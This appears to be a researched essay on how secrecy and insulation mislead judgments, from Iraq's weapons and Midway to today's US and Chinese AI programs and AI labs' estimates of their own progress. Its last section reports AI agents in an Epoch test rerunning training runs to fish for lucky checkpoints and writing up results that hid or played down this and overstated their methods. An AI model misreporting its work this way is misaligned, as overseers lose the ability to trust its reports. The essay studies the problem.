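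Past embarrassment made the analysts more credulous. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than the agencies had realized. The analysts were determined not to miss a hidden program again, so they treated a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding one well.

Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that Iraq has weapons, and inspectors search a suspected site and find nothing. If Iraq has weapons, a search has a 60 percent chance of finding nothing, and if it has none, the search is certain to find nothing. The analyst should now be about 84 percent sure, and after five independent searches that find nothing, about 41 percent sure. But an analyst who assumes that Iraq can hide anything will expect searches to find nothing whether or not it has weapons, and will still be 90 percent sure however many searches find nothing.

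After United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they found nothing at a supposed biological weapons plant and saw workers using the aluminum tubes to make rockets. The agencies did not reassess their conclusions. Jervis generally rejects the popular view that the White House pressured analysts into finding weapons, but he makes a partial exception for this period. He suspects that once people saw the war was coming anyway, they stopped examining the evidence carefully.

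### The war games before Midway

Japan's navy had a warning about its plan to capture Midway, an American base in the central Pacific, before it suffered any losses there. In early May 1942, the staff of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the main fleet, rehearsed the plan by moving ships on a table and throwing dice to decide the results of attacks. Yamamoto's chief of staff, Matome Ugaki, ran the games and could overrule the umpires.

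Masatake Okumiya, one of the umpires, described what happened in a book he wrote after the war with the naval aviator Mitsuo Fuchida. When American bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers in the game, Okumiya rolled dice and scored nine hits, which sank the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, so that only the *Kaga* sank, and then brought the *Kaga* back for the next part of the game. A month later, the Americans sank both ships and two more carriers in the real battle.

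This story may be unreliable, because historians have since shown that parts of Fuchida's account of the battle itself are false. Ugaki's ruling on the dice was also defensible, because in the real battle the bombers based at Midway hit no carriers, and dive bombers from American carriers did the damage.

The more important warning came when Ugaki asked during the games what the Japanese would do if American carriers appeared while their own planes were away attacking Midway. He got only a vague answer. Yamamoto told the carrier commander to keep half his planes armed for use against ships. On the day of the battle, the commander began rearming them to attack Midway instead, and was caught unprepared.

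The officers at the table had the warning, so a lack of information can't explain why they did so little about it. Yamamoto had won approval for his plan by threatening to resign, and the officer who kept the score also wanted the operation to go ahead. An AI program could make the same mistake by letting the people who want to release a model decide which safety test results count.

### How secrecy could do the damage

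Secrecy reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake. Suppose a plan contains a flaw that each qualified reader has a 5 percent chance of spotting. Ten independent readers have a 40 percent chance of catching it, while a hundred have a more than 99 percent chance. The ten readers of a secret plan are also likely to have similar training and the same briefing, which makes their chance lower than 40 percent.

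Many secret programs also divide their work into compartments, so people learn only what they need for their own jobs. This makes leaks less damaging, but it keeps doubts from reaching the people who should hear them. The only American official who had met Curveball came away skeptical of him. Most analysts did not know this, or how few sources they were relying on. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, did not know that experts disagreed about the aluminum tubes.

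People in one compartment may also assume that the proof they have not seen is in another. If everyone reasons this way, a whole government can be confident although nobody in it has good evidence. Jervis quotes a military intelligence official who heard Vice President Dick Cheney say he was sure about Iraq. The official thought that, with so many compartments, there was "a good chance that a guy that senior has seen stuff you haven't." Cheney had seen more, but much of it was wrong.

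The third effect is that people with secrets can stop listening to everyone else. In late 1968, Ellsberg warned Henry Kissinger, the incoming national security adviser, about what his new clearances would do to him. *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (Mother Jones, 2010) reprints part of the warning. Ellsberg said that whenever someone without clearances offered advice, Kissinger would wonder whether that person would say the same after seeing what Kissinger had seen. He said this exercise is so tiring that people give it up and stop listening. "You'll become incapable of learning from most people in the world," Ellsberg told him, however much experience those people had.

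In Nguyen's terms, secrecy first creates an epistemic bubble, because insiders never hear outsiders' views on the secret facts. Ellsberg describes how the bubble becomes an echo chamber, in which insiders hear outsiders but have a standing reason to ignore them, which is that outsiders lack secret information. This is sometimes a good reason, since such information can make an outsider's advice obsolete. But insiders can use it to dismiss any outsider on any subject, even one on which they have no secret information.

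Clearances also discourage people from speaking up. In a passage published by the National Security Archive, Ellsberg explains that officials fear losing the clearances their jobs depend on. Many have spent their lives proving that they can keep secrets, and being trusted becomes part of who they are.

Most of this account of how clearances change people comes from one man, Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and had strong views about secrecy. He said he had seen the change in his superiors, his colleagues and himself. His testimony is useful, but he did not measure the change. An experimenter could test part of the account by giving some people a "secret" briefing with no relevant facts and checking whether they took less advice afterwards.

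### Does open debate check illusions?

The political scientist Dominic Johnson argues that insulation does distort leaders' judgment. His book *Overconfidence and War* (2004) begins with positive illusions, the tendency of mentally healthy people to overrate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects. He thinks evolution favored these illusions because confident people try harder and bluff better. If so, leaders start out overconfident, even without a close-knit group or a secret program. But they should lose more of their illusions if they must defend a plan against informed opponents than if they discuss it with a few loyal advisers.

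He tests this by comparing crises that led to war, including those of 1914 and Vietnam, with two that did not, the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Cuban missile crisis. This is a better design than studying only wars, but peace does not prove that leaders were realistic. At Munich, Neville Chamberlain greatly overrated his ability to reach a lasting settlement with Hitler.

An experiment published in 2006 by Dominic Johnson and colleagues supports the first part of the argument. Players in a simulated conflict were overconfident about how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. They played individually at computers, without a group to conform to.

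The missile gap is some evidence against the idea that insulation distorts judgment, because the public debate was more mistaken than Eisenhower's closed circle. The warning from his secret panel leaked to the newspapers, and politicians and journalists debated Soviet missiles for years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Eisenhower was more skeptical, partly because he had seen photographs from secret U-2 spy plane flights, which he would not make public.

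Americans also debated Iraq openly for months before the invasion, and Congress voted on it. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argued in 2004 that this debate was not truly open, because the White House controlled the intelligence and chose what to release. That description fits both cases, and a debate cannot correct a factual error if one side controls the evidence. But if every failed debate is explained by saying it was not open enough, no case could count against the theory.

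The Cuban missile crisis is another difficult case for this argument, although Dominic Johnson counts it as support. Kennedy's advisers deliberated in secret for almost a week before the public knew there was a crisis. Secrecy gave them time to move away from their first idea, an air strike, without having to defend it publicly. Disagreement in front of someone who could change the decision was probably what helped, and that can happen in secret. Publicity might have made it harder for them to change their minds.

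### What famous failures can prove

All these cases are well known because something went wrong or nearly did, so they have the same weakness as the fiascoes from which Janis built his theory. Jervis suspects that successful intelligence judgments involve as much agreement as failed ones. Belfield chose his cases because they were mistaken races, though he acknowledges errors in the other direction. In one such error, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four.

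National-security programs are a particularly misleading sample for judging whether secrecy causes failure, because nearly all of them are secret. If governments run 100 secret programs and 10 open ones, and a tenth of each kind fail, historians will have ten secret failures to write about and only one open failure, even though secrecy made no difference. Historians also learn more about failures than about successes. The Senate committee examined the files on Iraq because the weapons were missing. If soldiers had found a stockpile, few people would have asked why nobody had checked Curveball's story.

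The Manhattan Project is the obvious control. Its leaders kept it as secret as the German project, divided it into compartments and gave the scientists a strong sense of mission, yet the project built a bomb in about three years. Secrecy cannot explain why only one project succeeded. It did not stop the Americans from judging their own technical progress well, because they could test whether a reactor worked. They misjudged Germany, on which they got very little feedback.

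In each case, people erred in the direction of what they already believed or feared. German physicists, whose country had discovered fission, overrated themselves, while many Allied physicists who had trained in Germany or fled it overrated the Germans. After missing a weapons program in 1991, American analysts wrongly concluded in 2002 that one existed. Insulation kept out the facts that would have changed their minds, though it did not create their beliefs.

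Insulation does seem to produce overprecision, though, because people stay just as sure while their information gets older. In 1945 the German scientists were still relying on what they had known about America in 1940. A well-calibrated group in their position would have said it had no idea who was ahead.

Secrecy alone therefore does not predict that an AI program will overstate its abilities. Leaders who are proud of their program will probably overrate it, while leaders who are afraid will probably overrate their rivals. Secrecy will make either mistake harder to correct, and either can lead to a race.

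## How exposed are today's state AI programs?

Pride led German physicists to overrate their own program, and fear led American officials to overrate Soviet missiles. The governments now competing over AI could make either mistake. Their chances of catching it depend on how insulated their leaders are, what happens to people who dissent, whether anyone independent tests the technology, and whether everyone knows which answer the leader wants. Outsiders can observe these conditions fairly well in the United States and less well in China. They can't observe what either government believes, because both classify their estimates of who is ahead.

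### What the two governments claim

In November 2024, the idea of a crash program for AI gained official support from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. According to MeriTalk, the first of the commission's 32 recommendations that month was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the commission considered the United States and China "neck and neck," with the leader varying by technology.

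A year later President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which borrowed the comparison with the Manhattan Project but has a different aim. The Department of Energy is combining its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a research platform, and hopes to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The military also plans to use the platform.

On its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the Trump administration promises that "our Nation will win." In the January AI strategy of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the military must "build on its lead over our adversaries." He listed American advantages, such as computing power, capital and two decades of combat data, but did not compare them with what China's forces can do. American troops spent most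 of those two decades fighting insurgents, so the data may be less useful against China.

In June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. In it, he called the American military the "most effective and moral" in history and wrote that competitors use AI with little regard for human oversight. Janis listed belief in the group's own morality and stereotypes of outsiders among the symptoms of groupthink. But this language is weak evidence of how officials reason in private, because presidents routinely praise their troops and the claim about competitors may be true.

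Chinese leaders are more modest about the present. In 2017 the government aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that Chinese AI had made great progress but was still weak in basic theory and key technologies. He urged officials to face the gap and work harder. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that a Chinese company had at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years.

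These claims about rank reveal less than they seem to, because almost any ranking supports the policy. Washington treats a lead as something to build on and a rival's progress as a reason to hurry, while Beijing treats a gap as a reason to spend more. Officials in either capital can therefore report good or bad news about rank without challenging their leader's plans. It would be harder for them to report that the rival is not racing, or that going more slowly would be safer.

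### Insulation

In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles, according to Xinhua's *美国国家情报总监出任白宫AI事务主管* (2026), a Chinese state news report. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

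This group is split into what Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions." Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. The venture capitalist David Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worry that regulation would slow development. The task force also plans to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

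But the factions seem to disagree only about how to win. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the task force, told Curi there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win. RAND's analysts argued just as freely in 1958 about how to respond to a Soviet lead that did not exist. Consulting more people will help only if some of them can question whether the race is necessary.

Plans for autonomous weapons reach Hegseth through fewer people. In September he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programs, and the project's two leaders report directly to him. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo in which they aim for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Congress must approve a new command, which gives outsiders a chance to object, but the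 leaders wrote that without new legislation Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Merging the programs could reduce waste, but it would also remove rival offices that have a reason to notice one another's failures.

The Pentagon has also brought in outsiders. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI. They know far more about AI than most generals. The Army said it would keep them away from projects that could benefit their companies. That does not address the selection effect, because people who have built careers on AI probably expect more from it than equally able people who have not.

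Xi has more control over whom he hears from. He has filled the party's top ranks with allies, and he chairs the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. No independent legislature or newspaper can force a disagreement into the open. He does meet specialists. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, attended a meeting with him in February 2025, and Zheng Nanning, a professor of AI, lectured at a Politburo meeting that April. Outsiders do not know whether either man told Xi anything unwelcome.

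### Penalties for bad news

Officials learn what is safe to report by watching what happens to their colleagues. In June 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency initially assessed that American air strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only months. Trump had said the strikes had obliterated it. In August Hegseth dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The Pentagon did not give a detailed reason, so the assessment may not have been the cause. But an analyst comparing American and Chinese AI could easily conclude that it was.

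Companies face penalties too. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, where the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, but agencies can grant waivers for up to a year. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to switch off or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. A government has good reason to want this, but a company that depends on military contracts may become slower to object when it thinks its model is unsuitable for a task.

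Research on China gives stronger grounds for expecting officials to keep bad news from their superiors. The political scientist Jeremy Wallace compared the economic growth that Chinese provinces reported with their electricity use, which is harder to fake. Reported growth exceeded growth in electricity use by a wider margin when provincial leaders were changing and good figures mattered most to careers. Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen obtained internal messages between a Chinese monitoring agency and senior officials. They found that reports systematically left out citizens' complaints of corruption that implicated lower officials or their associates. The report writers mostly omitted facts rather than inventing them.

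Omission could do the same damage in military AI, though neither study dealt with it. Suppose a trial of an AI system fails, and the news must go through officers at four levels, each with an 80 percent chance of passing it on. The top commander has only a 41 percent chance of hearing it. If half of all trials fail, a commander who hears no bad news should still think there is a 37 percent chance the trial failed.

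Xi has ways to learn about problems his subordinates hide. Xinhua journalists write confidential bulletins for leaders about problems they cannot report publicly, and party investigators look for officers who hide wrongdoing. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, for corruption. Such purges show that Xi can eventually discover what was hidden, but they also give the remaining officers more reason to hide their own failures.

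### What Chinese military researchers admit

Chinese officers and defense academics nevertheless write openly about their military's weaknesses. Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of their journal articles in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). These writers thought the armed forces had trouble collecting and managing the data needed to train military AI. They also worried about sensors, communications networks and testing methods, and some doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for combat.

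This self-criticism is part of an older habit. Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, has collected slogans the Chinese military uses to describe its own faults. One, the "five incapables," lists things some commanders cannot do, such as judge a situation or make an operational decision.

A military that punished every mention of weakness would not publish this. But Xi says China has gaps to close, so writing about the gaps is fairly safe, just as an Anthropic employee can safely say AI is dangerous. Researchers may also describe a weakness to get funding to fix it, or exaggerate it to mislead foreign readers. An article arguing that the military should not build its plans around AI at all would be better evidence of free debate.

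The articles are still useful evidence about rank. They give little sign that Chinese military researchers overrate their forces, and some may underrate them. But the articles predate today's AI agents, and outsiders can't tell how many of these doubts reach the Central Military Commission.

### Independent testing

Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office in 1983, after several weapons had failed badly. The office reports to Congress and the defense secretary on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

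The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its staffing table adds up to 89 authorized civilian positions before the cuts, 30 just after them and 45 by January 2026. A letter from lawmakers to Hegseth, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites GAO for a higher starting figure of 126. The testing office lost 66 or 76 percent of its civilian positions, depending on the starting figure, before it regained some.

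The office oversaw 173 weapons programs in 2025, down from 265 in 2024. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. They also lost access to test data for about two months after Hegseth ended contractor support.

Less testing can make a military look better to its own leaders. Suppose a tenth of weapons have a serious hidden flaw, and independent oversight catches 80 percent of these flaws. Overseeing all 265 programs would catch about 21 flaws and miss about 5. Overseeing only 173 of them would catch about 14 and miss about 13. Leaders would hear about fewer problems while troops received more than twice as many flawed weapons. The real effect is probably smaller, because the armed services also test their own weapons.

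New AI-enabled weapons may be especially likely to go without independent tests. The Pentagon has a purchasing route for systems it wants to field quickly, and testing staff told GAO that the services could use it to avoid some requirements. According to the lawmakers' letter, only 15 of roughly 110 programs on that route were on the office's list in February 2026.

Trump's June memorandum requires tests of military AI and calls for an AI test range and standard testing methods. But the defense and intelligence agencies are to write the methods for testing systems they will use themselves, so the memorandum adds little independent testing. The government's voluntary reviews of commercial models offer another check, as long as companies keep agreeing to them.

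Congress remains the strongest outside check, although its requests don't always get answers. It ordered the testing office to report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of a spending law, but the report had not arrived by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By the end of July, the office's unclassified annual reports were gone from its website. In a letter, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon whether its autonomous weapons group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

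China's armed forces test their own equipment, but no testing office reports to an independent legislature, and some of the authors Bresnick read considered testing a weakness. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so combat has not corrected any false impressions its commanders got from exercises. China is more exposed than the United States on this point, though the American advantage has shrunk since May 2025.

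### The leader's known preference

Hegseth has made it clear to the Pentagon that he wants speed. "Speed wins; speed dominates," he said, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In his January strategy, he asked for the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers," and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

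He may be right about some systems, since a flawed tool could be better than none in a war. But he stated it as a general rule, before anyone had tested how flawed a particular tool was. His main measures of progress are how quickly teams deploy AI, how much people use it and what difference it makes to their missions. A manager who delays a system to fix a fault will look slow immediately, but deploying it may look like a success until the fault causes trouble.

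The strategy has some protection against this, because teams must demonstrate their progress every month and Hegseth wants feedback from users within days. Soldiers will probably stop using a tool that obviously doesn't work, but they are less likely to notice the flaws in one that is usually right and fails only in rare, dangerous situations. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* wanted to know how the military would check that AI results were accurate before relying on them.

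Xi's enthusiasm for AI has affected officials too. In July 2025 he complained that whenever officials proposed new projects, they named AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and he asked whether every province should be developing them. His complaint suggests that officials copy what they think he wants, but also that he can recognize the problem and object.

These conditions make China's program more exposed to uncorrected mistakes than the American one, mainly because dissent is riskier in China and there are fewer independent checks. Yet American leaders make bolder claims about being ahead. Those claims may be accurate, since the best public AI models are American, but a lead in commercial models does not guarantee a lead in military use. The evidence that would settle who leads in military use is secret. Hegseth's strategy and Trump's memorandum both provide for classified annexes,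 and China publishes even less about its military decisions.

### Did a small circle convince Washington that AGI is near?

Five months before the commission proposed its Manhattan Project, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AGI would arrive by 2027 and that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. He thought perhaps a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was coming.

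Supporters of a crash program can argue that the circle is small because few people have seen the evidence, and that the government should act before everyone else catches up. Opponents can argue that a few people with similar backgrounds and something to gain have frightened the government into a race. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

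A belief that starts in a small group can still be true. Kannegieter argued that AGI by 2027 was doubtful because language models could not reason. AI systems have since found new mathematical proofs, so his claim about reasoning now looks weak.

The circle's small size matters more when officials count how many people agree. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance of AGI within three years, and that the odds should double with each independent expert who expects it. Three such experts would raise the chance to 67 percent. If all three got the idea from the same essay, they should count as one and raise it only to 33 percent.

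Expertise in AI is also little help in judging China's intentions. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission and an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI." The commission's report of nearly 800 pages gave no evidence for this, and it referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3," which never existed. The commissioners may have had secret evidence, but the public report reads as if they had accepted the premise of a race without checking it. A mistaken belief that China is racing can also become true, because an American crash program would give China a reason to start its own.

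Kannegieter's argument about policy has held up better than his technical one. He warned that leaders who think the contest will be over within a few years could "rationalize almost anything to win the AI race." With a decade to prepare, they would have time for safety research and for building trust between governments.

The circle's views did not take over the government, however. In August 2025 Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that predictions of a rapid leap to AGI had been wrong. Neither Hegseth's strategy nor Trump's June memorandum mentions AGI. Both are mainly about adopting AI that companies have built or will soon build, and a government can race to adopt such AI without expecting anything like human-level AI.

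Official language has changed since then. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence," according to Xinhua. Clayton has said the president wants the United States to "stay the leaders in superintelligence," according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). But if the term now covers every kind of AI, officials who use it may not be predicting anything. The government has not published their private forecasts, which would show whether they expect AGI soon.

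## How accurately do AI labs judge their own progress?

Governments classify their estimates of who is ahead in AI, so outsiders can't check them. Frontier labs reveal somewhat more. Their staff have answered surveys about how much AI speeds up their work, and outside researchers have measured some of the same things. Comparing the survey answers with the measurements shows both overestimates and underestimates of pace.

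### Developers who felt faster and were slower

The best-known check dates from early 2025, when AI coding tools were much weaker than they are now. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR with 16 programmers, who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use.

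For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the results were equivalent to:

- 76 minutes with AI, according to the developers' forecasts;
- 80 minutes, according to what they believed after the study;
- 119 minutes, according to the measurements.

Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted 61 minutes and machine learning experts, some of them from frontier labs, predicted 62.

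The developers' own records of their working times contradicted their impression. But they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way, so they could make this mistake without anyone suppressing dissent.

With so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. METR (2025) suspected that "AI slows down developers" might not be true in general, and thought the more reliable lesson was that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI."

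The slowdown did not recur with newer tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time and the new ones 4 percent less, though both results are consistent with no effect. The real gains were probably larger, because the keenest users of AI avoided the trial, and 30 to 50 percent of the developers who took part said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

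METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from late November, gave each participant an AI model and eight hours to make the same program for training AI run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The study covers only one task and compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

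### What people say AI is worth to them

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the question's wording, between 1.4 and 2 times for value.

AI can increase a researcher's speed by more than it increases the value of her work. Suppose she spends 30 hours a week on experiments that would take 40 without AI, and another 10 hours on charts that would have taken 80 and that she would not otherwise have made. She now does 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so she is 3 times as fast. But if the charts are only as useful as 8 hours of experiments done without AI, her work is worth 1.2 times as much as before. A lab that asks its staff about speed could therefore get accurate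 answers and still overestimate what AI has done for its research.

METR had reasons to think even the answers about value were too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. The researchers could look at the finished work of two of them, and were confident that both had overstated the gain. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results don't strictly conflict, because they came from mostly different people and the trial measured speed rather than value. Only about 2 percent of the people the researchers emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

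METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that knowing about the error helped them correct it. If so, a lab could improve its staff's estimates with little effort by showing them past estimates next to the measurements. But METR's staff may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do. They could also be conforming to the skeptical finding their organization is known for. Nobody has timed their work with and without AI, so their estimates aren't necessarily the most accurate.

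### Sixteen employees and a safety decision

Errors like these matter more when a lab relies on staff opinion to decide whether a model is dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to the report, none of the 16 believed it could.

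METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in this evidence. One was that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." The survey would have looked equally reassuring whether all 16 employees privately put the chance at 40 percent or at 1 percent.

The survey's wording may also have pushed employees towards a low answer. The introduction described the survey as a main input for "ruling out or in" one of Anthropic's higher safety levels. The crucial question was in a table with a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months."

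Five of the 16 nevertheless chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five individually and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only on high answers creates a bias. If three people misread a question and answer too high, and three others misread it and answer too low, the company will correct the first three mistakes and keep the other three.

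One of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic counted this person as a "no." An accurate summary would be that 15 employees put the chance below 50 percent and one gave no direct answer. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that accounted for a correction METR expected Anthropic to make. For future surveys, METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option such as "<1% chance." Anthropic's report on its later Mythos model included a larger survey, a Slack poll of 130 people.

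METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of any credible report, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two strongest models on its index of capabilities. The 16 employees were therefore probably right, but their answers gave outsiders little reason to believe them.

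The same people reported productivity gains from the model of between 30 and 700 percent, with an average of 152 percent, according to SmarterX. Someone can find a tool very useful without thinking it could replace a colleague, so the two answers are consistent. But a lab could choose which one to quote depending on whether it wanted to sound advanced or safe.

### Faster staff and faster progress

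By the summer, Anthropic was estimating how much AI sped up its research as a whole. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding it up significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

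METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers this August report, agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic publicly understated how fast it was progressing. A company trying to impress investors would overstate its progress, but one reporting whether it has reached a danger threshold has a reason to place itself just below it. However, an honest estimate this close to the threshold could fall on either side.

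Individual employees gave much higher figures for their own work. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls in October, staff said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate.

These figures measure different things, so both could be right. Even when AI speeds up some tasks, researchers still have to wait for training runs and decide which experiments to try. If AI makes 55 percent of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. The staff would be right about their own work, but anyone who assumed that the lab's progress had also sped up 12-fold would overestimate the speedup by a factor of six.

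Other companies have run into the same limit. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI tools made coding more productive, but that the gains did not fully carry through to the software the firms produced. When firms used AI agents, code review limited the gains because it took longer and required more revisions. Kwa, a METR researcher, has similarly argued that a jump in Anthropic's code output need not mean an equal jump in research progress, though some METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

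METR's own estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, using Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup.

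According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked why, the company replied in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White also writes that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make them hard to verify.

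Brinsa reports that Anthropic's researchers had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI, and co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. Groupthink would probably have led them to settle on an answer.

### When AI writes the progress report

Labs increasingly use AI agents to run experiments and write up the results. If the write-ups are too favorable, staff could become overconfident just by believing what they read.

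*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that shows how this could happen. Epoch gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way of training a model. It then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much Sol's slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

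The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a good score by luck. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints," meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own. Both write-ups also described the methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or borrowed heavily from earlier work.

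Picking the best of several uncertain results makes that result look better than it is. For the best of ten runs, the overestimate averages about 1.5 times the typical variation between runs.

A lab could make many such mistakes at once. Say its agents finish 100 projects, of which 10 produce something useful. If the write-ups present all 10 as successes, along with 30 of the 90 failures, a manager who trusts them will count 40 successes instead of 10.

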